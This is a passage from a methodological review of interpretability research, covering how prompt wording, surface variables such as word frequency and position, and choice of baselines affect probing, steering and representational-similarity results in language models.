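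Noël estimates that about nine framings would reach a reliability of 0.80, but only if the four models differ as much as their published scores, which span 0.102. Noël's averages over 36 framings span only 0.023. With differences that small, no number of framings would be enough without more items.

The 36 framings also provide less evidence than 36 independent wordings would, because they combine only 12 openings. If one opening has an unusual effect on one model, that effect appears in six framings. Noël found a reliability of 0.257 for the full set when accounting for this overlap, and 0.629 when treating the framings as independent.

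These coefficients are based on only four models. Noël repeated the experiment on two other series, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The reliabilities in this table are for one framing, and Noël computed them the same way for all three series, so the Qwen2.5 value differs slightly from the one above.

| Series | Models | Correlation of score with size | Framings with a positive correlation | Variance due to model | Reliability |
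|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

Both positive and negative signs appeared in every series. Reliability was always low, but it varied more than twentyfold. In OLMo-2, larger models scored higher under most framings, and ten framings would give a reliability of 0.80 with the differences Noël measured there.

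Estimates based on only a few models can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an analysis of models' behaviour, compared five models on four safety benchmarks, each with four kinds of surrounding software. The reliability of the ranking was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for the Qwen2.5 coefficient, but it is based on only four models, so it is unlikely to be precise.

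Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used the same method and found that wording had a large effect on models' answers. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, through five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. In the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format, and the remaining 12.4% was common to all formats. Even after averaging over the five formats, the reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348, and Hung estimates that 38 formats would be needed to reach 0.80.

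### Scores without evaluation content

A score can also be high without measuring evaluation awareness. Noël trained a classifier only on which words appear in each of the 400 scoring prompts. It separated test from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguished the two groups. Devbunova's experiment with benchmark and casual formats showed the same weakness in other data.

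The word classifier's higher AUROC shows that any direction that responds to format or source can score well. It does not show that the classifier is better than the directions, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of these prompts, while the directions came from separate prompts.

Noël built content-free directions from Manek's published prompts. Manek's direction is the average difference between two versions of each of 204 questions, with the answer letter swapped between them. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging and changed nothing else, so the direction no longer consistently pointed from one kind of answer to the other. Manek's code contained two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tested four models with both.

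The content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They exceeded the published score in two of the eight cases, both for the largest Qwen2.5 model, where the published score was 0.190 and the content-free averages were 0.220 and 0.203. With one layout, only one model's published score was at least two standard deviations above its content-free average. With the other layout, two other models met this threshold, but that one did not.

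A meaningless direction can score this well because the two groups of prompts differ in many directions at once. Suppose the groups' averages differ by a vector δ in d dimensions, and the total variance within the groups is V. Along a random direction, the squared difference between the averages is |δ|²/d on average, and the variance is V/d. The d cancels, so the squared separation in standard deviations is |δ|²/V. If that ratio is 1/16, the groups are typically 0.25 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. In Noël's data, the predicted average AUROC for a random direction at a single layer was 0.570, and the measured average was 0.599. Choosing the best of dozens of layers raises the score further.

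Noël found the same problem when testing directions for refusal with harmful and harmless instructions, where the word classifier again had an AUROC of 0.993. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, only three scores were at least two standard deviations above the content-free average. Scores on such prompts are therefore weak evidence that models represent being tested, though these results do not show that models lack such a representation.

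### Which published claims survived

Noël reanalysed both earlier studies using their released data. Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that scores rise with model size held up under the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models usually have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances of a high score. Subtracting the score expected from this choice alone lowered the correlation between score and model size across 15 models only from +0.600 to +0.561.

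The correction does not account for the prompt's wording, because the scores still come from one framing. Noël also could not test content-free directions on these models, because that would have required the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The evidence is weaker for Manek's claim that the best layer moves to a different depth in larger models. Several layers often scored almost equally, so a different sample of items could change which one scored highest. Resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst. The best layer's depth may still change with model size, but this method isn't precise enough to determine whether it does.

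Testing several framings can also help explain an odd result. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high, and they cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. Leaked questions should raise a model's score under any framing. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under only half of the framings, so finding that small models outscore large ones is not enough on its own to identify a leak.

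### Emotion vectors in twelve models

Wording is one of many choices that papers often leave unstated. Noël also wrote 12 versions of the analysis code, all consistent with the published description but differing in details such as which tokens to average. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

Even so, different models can agree closely when the method stays fixed. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) studied 21 emotions in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (six base models and their instruction-tuned versions). Jeong gave every model the same short passages about each emotion. An emotion's vector was the average hidden state at the last token of its passages, minus the average over all the emotions. Jeong then computed the cosines between all 210 pairs of emotion vectors in each model and correlated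 them across models.

Among five of the six instruction-tuned models, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Gemma-3 1B's correlations with the other five were only 0.53 to 0.63. Its base version had correlations of about 0.2 with every other model, but Jeong considers the base version's cosines unreliable because its hidden states all pointed in nearly the same direction.

Jeong then compared different ways of extracting the vectors from the same model. In one alternative, the model writes texts that express an emotion, and the researcher reads the hidden states from those texts.

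| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing texts | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings, both writing texts | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit precision, both writing texts | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The eight settings included the number of prompts and samples, the length of the texts, the layer, the token and the baseline subtracted from each vector. Changing them together removed almost all agreement between two tables from the same model. Jeong did not vary them separately, so it is unclear which ones matter most.

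This result limits a conclusion from Jeong's earlier paper, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). In that paper, the emotions were better separated when models wrote texts than when they read passages. This held in all seven comparisons, with an extremely large standardised effect in one model. But the variation used to calculate that effect was measured by leaving out one of ten stories at a time, so the repeats shared most of their stories and all their settings. Such a test can make a result look very precise even if it would change under different settings. Jeong now treats the advantage as specific to one configuration.

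### How both results can be true

Agreement between models and agreement between methods are separate questions. Suppose the values in each table are the sum of four independent parts:

- a part common to all models and methods, with variance c
- a part that all models share when the method is the same, with variance s
- a part specific to the model, with variance m
- a remainder

Let c be the variance shared across models and methods, s the variance specific to the method, and m the variance specific to the model. If the variances add up to 1, two models measured with the same method have a correlation of c + s, and one model measured with two methods has a correlation of c + m. Jeong's average correlation between models was 0.83, and the correlation between reading and writing was 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama. On these figures, c would be at most 0.36, so more than half of the agreement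 between models would be specific to reading those passages in that way.

The correlation between the two versions that differed in eight settings may underestimate what their methods have in common, because noise also lowers correlations. One version used a single prompt and one sample per emotion, so a few odd texts could have changed its whole table. If one table has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, their correlation is only √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.30, even when the underlying pattern is identical. Running the same settings twice would show how much of the disagreement is noise, but Jeong does not report such a test.

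The comparison of settings is also hard to interpret. The text describes one of the two versions as 8-bit, while a figure caption describes it as 16-bit. The caption fits the numbers better, because the text also treats this version as identical to the 8-bit version in the last row of the table, and two identical versions could not have correlations of 0.019 and 0.215 with the same third table. In Mistral, the tables from reading at 16 bits agreed better with those from writing at 8 bits (0.41) than with those from writing at 16 bits (0.09), although the 8-bit version differs from the reading version in one more respect. This is hard to explain if each change has a stable effect of its own.

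### Whether shared texts raise agreement

Jeong suggests three possible reasons why the models agree: the training objective, overlapping training data and the way human language describes emotion. The shared passages may also contribute. If the passages for "afraid" and "nervous" both describe a person waiting alone at night, every model may place "afraid" and "nervous" close together because of the scene. Using many different passages per emotion would reduce this effect. The main text mentions several passages per emotion, but an appendix refers to 21 passages, which could mean only one each.

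*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern in models that process both text and images. It compared vectors for six emotions from seven sources, including generated stories and photographs of faces. The median RSA correlation was 0.95 between different models given the same source and 0.66 between different sources given to the same model, so changing the source changed the geometry more than changing the model did. However, this comparison covered only three models, six emotions form only 15 pairs, and one collection of photographs accounted for much of the largest differences between sources.

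Two networks can even score as highly similar without having learned anything in common. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared image networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how far the same pairs of items have similar activations in both networks. In the first layer, two networks with heavily randomised weights scored 0.99 and two related trained networks scored 0.95, because similar images produced similar activations whatever the weights were. When they removed the similarity of the images themselves by regression, the scores fell to 0.43 for the randomised networks and 0.72 for the trained ones.

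Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, also compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found a higher average CKA between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained models (0.612). High CKA on shared texts therefore does not by itself show that training led the models to the same concepts.

Shared inputs do not guarantee high agreement. Gemma-3 1B was given the same passages as the other models and still differed from them. Some agreement does survive stricter tests. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared vision models with language models of different sizes. Ordinary CKA rose with model size, but this trend vanished after correcting for the models' width and depth. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained strong.

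Two additions to Jeong's experiment would help settle the matter. Running the same passages through versions of the models with random weights would show how much agreement the passages produce without training. Giving each model different passages about the same emotions would show how much agreement remains when the models share only the concepts.

### Prompts that move the best layer

The prompt can also change which layer of a network seems to represent meaning most clearly. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) had eight models repeatedly choose, for each of 5,000 nouns, the two most closely related words from a list of 16. They turned these choices into a table of similarities and correlated it with the similarities between the models' hidden states at every layer.

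One study extracted each noun's hidden state in four ways. Three used a single prompt that focused on the word, such as a question about its meaning. The fourth averaged the noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences. Behaviour and hidden states agreed best at about 30% of the network's depth on average with the word-focused prompts, and at about 72% with the ordinary sentences. In a 32-layer model, these depths correspond to about layers 10 and 23.

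A researcher who used only one kind of prompt could conclude that word meaning is clearest early in the network or late in it, depending on the prompt. The three word-focused prompts gave similar results despite their different wording, so the kind of context seems to matter more here than the exact words. Agreement between models was also higher with the word-focused prompts. The average correlation between a model's hidden-state similarities and those of the other models was 0.79 to 0.80 with these prompts, but 0.57 with ordinary sentences.

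### When different directions have similar effects

Some conclusions drawn from a direction can hold even when the direction changes with the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built steering directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven types of prompt for each behaviour. Cosine similarities between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of this variation arose because the hidden states were read at different tokens, since some prompts already contained the answer and others stopped just before it.

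Despite these differences, all seven types of prompt moved the model's answers towards the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer with each type, and the correlations between many of the types were above 0.8.

Results from different types of prompt agreed much less on individual questions, and some were negatively correlated. Steering moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of the questions. A single type of prompt may therefore be enough to estimate which behaviours are easiest to steer in this model, but not to predict how steering will affect a particular answer.

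## Removing a surface variable by design or by calculation

Researchers can remove a surface variable by choosing texts in which it does not differ between the groups, or by estimating its effect afterwards and subtracting it. Choosing the texts is usually safer because it does not require knowing how the variable changes the activations, but suitable texts do not always exist. Subtraction works on any set of texts, but it removes only the kind of effect that the estimation formula describes.

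### Matched and crossed word lists

Matching means choosing items so that the groups have similar values of the surface variable. A loose match can leave a large difference between the groups. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) compared concrete with abstract German nouns and kept each word's frequency within one standard deviation of the pool's average, a band from 2.06 to 3.60 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is to base 10, two words in the band can differ up to 35-fold in frequency. Researchers should therefore compare the groups' average frequencies as well as check that every word falls in the band.

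Crossing is a stricter method that requires each value of the concept to occur equally often with each value of the surface variable. The noun list in *When More Becomes Less* is a good example. Its 261 hand-picked nouns are balanced over four cells: concrete and common, concrete and rare, abstract and common, and abstract and rare. The boundary between rare and common is 5.0 on the Zipf scale, or 100 occurrences per million words. The scale is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words.

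A small example shows why the balance matters. Suppose that being concrete adds 2 to a word's activation along some direction and being common adds 3:

| | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0 | 3 |
| Concrete | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a measured activation value is 0 for rare abstract words, and that concreteness adds 2 and being common adds 3. If 80% of the concrete words but only 20% of the abstract words are common, the concrete words average 4.4 and the abstract words 0.6. The difference is 3.8, almost twice the true effect of concreteness. With equal numbers of words in all four groups, the averages are 3.5 and 1.5, and the difference is 2. The researcher can also compare concrete with abstract words separately among common and rare words, which would reveal an effect that exists only for common words.

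Sorting words into two frequency levels still leaves frequency differences within each cell, because "common" covers both a word that occurs 100 times per million and one that occurs 2,000 times. The repetition study therefore also used frequency as a continuous predictor. Frequency alone explained 0.3% of the variance in the main outcome, the change in output probability, compared with 18.6% for the model and the prompt wording. Frequency could still have a large effect on the hidden states, which this outcome does not measure directly.

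Random assignment can replace exact crossing when there are many combinations. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gave models lists of 20 statements of the form "the [object] is in Box [letter]" and trained one probe to read a statement's place in the list and another to read the object. The objects changed places at random between prompts, so an object's identity gave no information about position. With 82 objects, 20 places and 20,000 training examples, each object appears in each place about 12 times on average. The counts vary by chance, but the imbalance shrinks with more prompts.

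Crossing controls only for the variables that the researcher crosses. For example, Devbunova's four groups of evaluation prompts crossed context with format, but the prompts for each context still came from separate datasets.

### One-token filters and a fixed readout position

A one-token filter keeps only the words that a model's tokeniser encodes as a single token, so researchers have to repeat it for each tokeniser. About 168 of the 261 nouns in the repetition study passed the filter for every model. Comparisons between models should use this shared set so that every model is tested on the same words.

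Filtering for single-token words can undo a balanced design, because tokenisers split rare words more often and the filter removes more of them. The researcher should therefore balance the list again after filtering. The study accepted a noun if it was a single token either with or without a space before it. A noun that passes only without the space could still be split in the middle of a sentence, so a stricter filter would test each word exactly as it appears in the prompt.

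A researcher can fix the readout position by putting every item into a frame with the same number of tokens and reading the hidden state at the same later token, such as the final full stop. This equalises position and token identity, and it avoids the first token's massive activation. The method assumes that information about the item has reached the chosen token, and the result may hold only at that token.

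*When More Becomes Less* gives an example of that last problem. The study repeated a noun up to 30 times in a prompt and measured how likely the model was to produce it next. Immediately after the repetitions, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models tested. When a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is" came in between, the probability typically rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, it was 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. Both readout positions were fixed, but they would have led to opposite conclusions about the effect of repetition.

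The same study's length control does not separate length from repetition. Because more copies also make the prompt longer, the control replaced the 30 copies with 30 random nouns, and the target noun's probability fell to about 0.001 or less. The paper's conclusion was that exact repetition, not length, causes the decline. But the random nouns did not include the target, so its probability would have been low at any length. A better test would use three copies of the target followed by 27 other nouns.

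### Subtracting the mean

The simplest calculation subtracts the average hidden state h̄ from every hidden state:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ − h̄.

Subtracting the mean activation across texts removes whatever all the texts share, such as the effect of a common template. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) does this before computing distances, which it defines as one minus the Pearson correlation. The correlation also subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates. This removes only a shift that is equal in every coordinate, so correlation distance alone would not remove the effect of a template.

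Centred vectors have an average cosine near 0 whatever their arrangement. They add up to zero, so the dot products over all ordered pairs of different vectors add up to minus the sum of their squared lengths. If the n vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.05 for 20 prompts. A low average after centring does not show that the vectors point evenly in all directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found GPT-2 vectors that lay mostly along one line after centring. Random pairs had an average cosine near 0 because the vectors pointed both ways along the line.

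Subtracting a single mean also leaves the effects of category-specific templates, as the earlier example with one template per category showed. Subtracting each template's mean removes these effects, but if each category has its own template, it also removes any real average difference between the categories. This correction is useful only if each template is used for prompts from both categories.

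Rajaee and Pilehvar tried a version that does not need known categories. They clustered the hidden states and subtracted each cluster's mean. On a scale where 1 means the vectors spread evenly in all directions, BERT's score was 0.01 with one overall mean subtracted and 0.26 with the means of 20 clusters subtracted. RoBERTa's score rose from 0.015 to 0.60, while GPT-2's stayed close to 0. Subtracting one mean therefore removes only part of the uneven structure. But clusters can reflect meaning as well as surface form, so subtracting their means can also remove average differences in meaning.

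### Subtracting a random-pair baseline

Ethayarajh adjusted for anisotropy by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs:

adjusted similarity = measured average cosine − average cosine of random words from different contexts.

Subtracting a baseline, the average cosine between random words, from a cosine similarity corrects for how alike all hidden states are. Each layer needs its own baseline, which Ethayarajh estimated from 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences. If the adjusted similarity between one word's hidden states in different sentences is negative, they are less alike than those of random words. The adjustment can change a conclusion. For example, words in the same sentence have high cosines in GPT-2, but they are no more similar than random words.

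Subtracting the same baseline from two groups at the same layer cannot remove a difference between them. If everyday words average 0.80, technical words 0.70 and random words 0.60, the adjusted values are 0.20 and 0.10, and the gap is still 0.10. Checking whether frequency or token count causes the gap requires a separate baseline for each group, computed from unrelated words with the same frequencies and token counts as that group. Adjusted values are also hard to compare between layers, because they can reach 0.40 where the baseline is 0.60 but only 0.01 where it is 0.99.

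Jeong found a related limit when comparing emotion RDMs from different models. The first plan was to correct each model's RDM for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline a and dividing by the spread b:

d′ = (d − a)/b.

Subtracting a baseline from every distance in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) and dividing by a positive constant b cannot change its correlation with another RDM. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, which stay the same. In the Pearson correlation, the baseline cancels, and the covariance and the product of the standard deviations change by the same factor. For example, the distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in one model and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in another have a Pearson correlation of 0.93. Subtracting 0.1 from the first set and dividing by 0.1 gives 0, 1 and 3, and the correlation is still 0.93.

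Jeong suggests that a nonlinear transformation, or a correction to the vectors before computing cosines, could change the result. A Spearman correlation depends only on ranks, so a transformation that preserves order would not change it. Correcting the vectors is more promising.

Jeong instead recommends reporting each model's anisotropy and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, for example, had an anisotropy of 0.997. But Jeong measured anisotropy on uncentred hidden states from neutral sentences and built the RDMs from centred emotion vectors. A large shared vector raises anisotropy, but centring removes it from the RDMs, so high anisotropy alone does not make an RDM unreliable. Comparing RDMs computed separately from two halves of the emotion passages would measure reliability directly.

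### Removing the largest components

*All-but-the-Top* (2017) proposed a correction to the vectors themselves, originally for word embeddings that do not depend on context. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector.
2. Run PCA to find the top d components, u₁, …, u_d.
3. Subtract each vector's component along each of these directions: v′ = v − Σₖ (uₖ·v)uₖ.

The researcher chooses d, the number of top components to remove. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that the reason for removing them is that they reflect word frequency, which is arguably unrelated to meaning. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) objects that frequency helps separate function words from content words, which matters for search engines, and that removing the top components does not always improve performance.

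PCA orders components by variance, regardless of what they represent. If four words have every combination of ±5 on a frequency direction and ±3 on a meaning direction, removing the first component deletes frequency. If the sizes are swapped, it deletes meaning and leaves frequency.

In some models the method removes surface structure. In multilingual BERT, words no longer clustered by frequency once Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the dominant directions. In their cluster-based study, removal also brought similarity scores closer to human ratings. GPT-2's rank correlation with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs rose from 0.25 to 0.56 when they removed one set of components for all words, and to 0.62 when they removed separate components for each cluster.

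The correction removed grammatical information as well as frequency. The top directions reflected sentence structure for full stops, commas and words such as "the", and tense for verbs. In GPT-2, two uses of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were on average 48.2 apart, closer than two uses with the same meaning in different tenses (50.9). After the correction, these distances were 9.53 and 9.49, so uses with the same meaning were slightly closer. This helps in a study of word senses, but would remove much of the relevant information from a study of tense.

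In newer models, the top components can encode topic. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that the top components separate broad subjects, such as physics from other fields, while the smaller ones may hold finer distinctions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for semantic contrasts in Llama 3 models and found that the first three components of these directions closely matched the structure of human ratings. This evidence is less direct because the components came from chosen semantic directions rather than from all the hidden states.

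*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed components while a model was answering questions. At certain layers, removing the first component eliminated the usual response format, and the model answered directly. Removing the second and third damaged its explanations. This was a case study, but it suggests that removing just one component beyond those that carry format can also remove content.

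Better agreement with human ratings does not prove that a correction has uncovered the model's knowledge of meaning. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) applied similar corrections to sentence vectors made by averaging untrained, random token vectors. These scored almost as well on sentence similarity as vectors from BERT. A likely reason is that similar sentences share words, and a correction that gives less weight to very common words makes this overlap easier to detect.

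### Residualising

Residualising targets a named variable instead of whatever varies most. For each dimension j of the hidden state, the researcher fits a regression on the surface variable z and keeps the remainder:

hᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼzᵢ + rᵢⱼ, where bⱼ = cov(z, hⱼ)/var(z).

The later analysis uses the residual r in place of the activation h. Take one dimension and four words, two abstract and two concrete, and suppose that the activation equals log frequency, plus 2 if the word is concrete. If each pair has log frequencies of 1 and 3, the activations are 1 and 3 for the abstract words and 3 and 5 for the concrete ones. Regressing activation on log frequency gives a slope of 1, with residuals of −1 for both abstract words and +1 for both concrete ones. The residuals no longer vary with frequency, but the concrete words are still 2 higher.

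Residualising removes a variable's effect only to the extent that the regression can fit the shape of that effect. Fitting the wrong shape can even reverse a correlation, as the corrections of path directness for length showed. With few items, residualising also removes variation that matches the variables only by chance. Five random variables would explain on average 5/19, or 26%, of the variance among 20 prompts.

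Regressing out position with a straight line works especially badly when the position code is periodic. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state go round a circle k times over N positions, as sin(2πkt/N) and cos(2πkt/N). The sine's correlation with the position t is about −0.78/k, or −0.16 for five turns, and the cosine's is about 0. With five turns, the regression therefore removes about 2% of the variance in the first coordinate and almost none in the second. A plot of the residuals would still show a circle that comes entirely from position.

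Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on all the position vectors of the smallest GPT-2 except the first. Three components explained about 90% of the variance, and the vectors traced a helix, which combines a circle with steady movement along an axis. Regression on position removes the movement along the axis but leaves most of the circle. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models compared had a clear helix. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, the first 100 or so positions depart from the helix, so short prompts may need a different correction. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) likewise found both a wave-like and a linear effect of position in GPT-2's attention.

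Adding sine and cosine terms to the regression can help if the researcher knows the period. But a curve fitted to one range may fail in another. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to a model's hidden states for the number of characters in a line. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Song and Zhong subtract a separate average for each position, which requires no assumption about the curve's shape but needs many texts that cover every position.

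### Nuisance RDMs and partial correlation

In RSA, the data are distances between pairs of items, so the surface variable has to become a table of distances too. For word frequency, each entry of this nuisance RDM is the absolute difference between two words' log frequencies. Partial correlation then measures how far two RDMs agree after accounting for the third:

r(xy given z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz)/√[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

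If a model RDM and a human RDM correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.60 with the frequency RDM, their partial correlation controlling for frequency is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, less than half the original correlation. If each correlated at only 0.10 with the frequency RDM, the partial correlation would be 0.49. Partial correlation gives the same result as residualising both RDMs on the frequency RDM and correlating the residuals.

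Researchers can control for several surface variables at once by entering all the RDMs into one regression. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared small language models with brain scans of 102 adults learning an artificial language. They predicted the brain RDMs from the models' RDMs and three nuisance RDMs, for text length, experiment block and an untrained model. The untrained model accounts for similarity that comes from the texts and the network's design rather than from training. The model trained to predict the next word still made the largest unique contribution.

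Cui and colleagues used the same idea to compare image networks. They subtracted from each network's similarity matrix K a multiple of the matrix K⁰ for the images themselves:

K′ = K − αK⁰,

where α makes the remaining entries as small as possible in total squared size. This assumes that similarity between inputs has a linear, additive effect. The subtraction can also leave a matrix that no set of vectors could produce, so Cui and colleagues had to remove its negative eigenvalues before computing some similarity measures.

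A nuisance RDM of frequency differences cannot capture every effect of frequency. In the earlier example of an outlier coordinate, two common words were much more similar than two rare ones, although the frequency difference was zero for both pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states spread more widely for common words, which raises the same problem. A second nuisance RDM containing each pair's average frequency could account for such effects.

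The correction also has to apply to the same measure as the claim. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared word meanings across 81 languages, using RSA to see which domains of meaning differ most. Its frequency check instead measured the cosine distance between individual words, and it used English word frequencies for every language. Frequency had an effect in both models tested. The paper warns that the check does not show the RSA result to be independent of frequency.

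### When a control removes meaning

If concrete words really are more common than abstract ones, removing frequency also removes some of the difference due to concreteness, which is called over-control. In the earlier four-word example, activation equals log frequency, plus 2 for concrete words. If the abstract words instead have log frequencies of 1 and 2 and the concrete words 3 and 4, the activations are 1, 2, 5 and 6. Regression on frequency then gives a slope of 1.8 instead of the true 1, because the slope absorbs part of the concreteness effect. The residuals are 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2, so the concrete words are only 0.4 higher on average, although the true effect is still 2.

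In general, the share of the concept's effect that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the concept and the surface variable. Here r² is 0.8, so a fifth remains. Putting concreteness and frequency into the same regression would recover the full effect of 2. But with real, noisy data, the standard error of that estimate would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as in a balanced design of the same size.

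Matching has a similar drawback. To match concrete and abstract words for frequency, a researcher may have to choose unusually rare concrete words and unusually common abstract ones. The result may not hold for typical words.

Some surface variables can hardly be separated from meaning. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared language models' representations of image captions with brain activity in people looking at the images. It also built RDMs from only the token counts of each caption, and these accounted for a substantial part of the agreement between the models and the brain. Counts of whole words gave a similar result. The agreement therefore does not require a model to represent how words combine. But two captions that contain "dog" are usually both about dogs, so removing word overlap would remove much of what the captions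 mean.

Which variables to remove depends on the claim. Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether a model's word choices contain information specific to its own hidden states. They predicted the similarities between hidden states for held-out words, using lexical measures and the average similarities in other models as baselines. Adding the model's word choices to these baselines improved the prediction. Removing what the models share makes sense for this question, but it would remove much of the evidence in a study of whether models represent word meaning.

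### Concreteness as an omitted variable

An omitted variable can be part of meaning, as Iaia and colleagues found when they compared human and model similarity judgements. They asked 40 participants to pick the odd one out from sets of three German nouns, covering each of the 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns once. They turned the answers into an RDM and compared it with RDMs from five models. The human RDM correlated at 0.53 with word2vec and 0.51 with fastText, two older models with one fixed vector per word, and at 0.37, 0.24 and 0.14 with German versions of BERT large, BERT base and GPT-2.

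Such correlations could reflect many fine distinctions of meaning that people and models share, or mainly one broad dimension, such as concreteness. To test this, the team residualised the models' vectors on concreteness, using a regression fitted on a separate training set of about 770 words, and recomputed the correlations. Agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average and by 26% for word2vec, which would lower its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, word length or similarity in spelling had a significant effect in only some models, and the effect was always below 7.6%.

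The human RDM also had a partial correlation of 0.53 with an RDM built from participants' concreteness ratings, after controlling for frequency, length and spelling. None of these three variables was related to the human RDM after controlling for concreteness. The concreteness dimension that people and models share is therefore unlikely to be a frequency or length effect. But most of the agreement between people and models remained without concreteness, so it is only part of what they have in common.

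The word list somewhat favoured this result. Iaia and colleagues chose 16 of the 40 nouns for being especially concrete or abstract and matched those for frequency, length and spelling. Length could have little effect, since the matched words all had five to nine letters. Frequency could have more, because another 16 nouns were especially common or rare, though the list still covered less than the natural range of frequencies.

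Concreteness may also be the wrong name for the dimension. In these 40 words, concreteness correlated at 0.93 with imageability, or how easily a word brings an image to mind. Removing imageability changed the agreement in four of the five models, though less than removing concreteness did. Separating the two would require words that are concrete but hard to picture, or abstract but easy to picture. The experiment also used the input embeddings of BERT and GPT-2, which no layer had processed, so it does not show whether concreteness has the same role in hidden states within a sentence.

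## Baselines and significance tests

After matching or subtracting surface variables, a researcher still has to choose a baseline for the result. A probe with 85% accuracy on two equally common classes clearly beats guessing, but a classifier that saw only word lengths might reach 80%. Each baseline in the table tests one kind of alternative explanation, so beating one can leave others open.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
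|---|---|---|
| A random label for each word (control task) | The probe memorised each word's label | A surface variable that differs between the real classes |
| A classifier that sees only surface variables | Those variables alone give the same score | Surface variables missing from the list |
| The same network with random weights | The input and the network's design alone give the same score | A surface variable that the network learned to represent |
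| Labels shuffled across all items | Chance | Any surface variable that differs between the classes |
| Labels shuffled within matched groups | Chance and the matched variables | Unmatched variables |

### Control tasks

A probe can learn that "walk" is usually a verb without detecting how a particular sentence uses it. To measure this kind of memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which uses the method for parts of speech, describes two steps:

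1. Give each distinct word a random label.
2. Put that label on every occurrence of the word.

A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Walk" might always be labelled an adverb, for example, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points.

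Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They also found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, were hardly more accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on random representations, but were much more selective.

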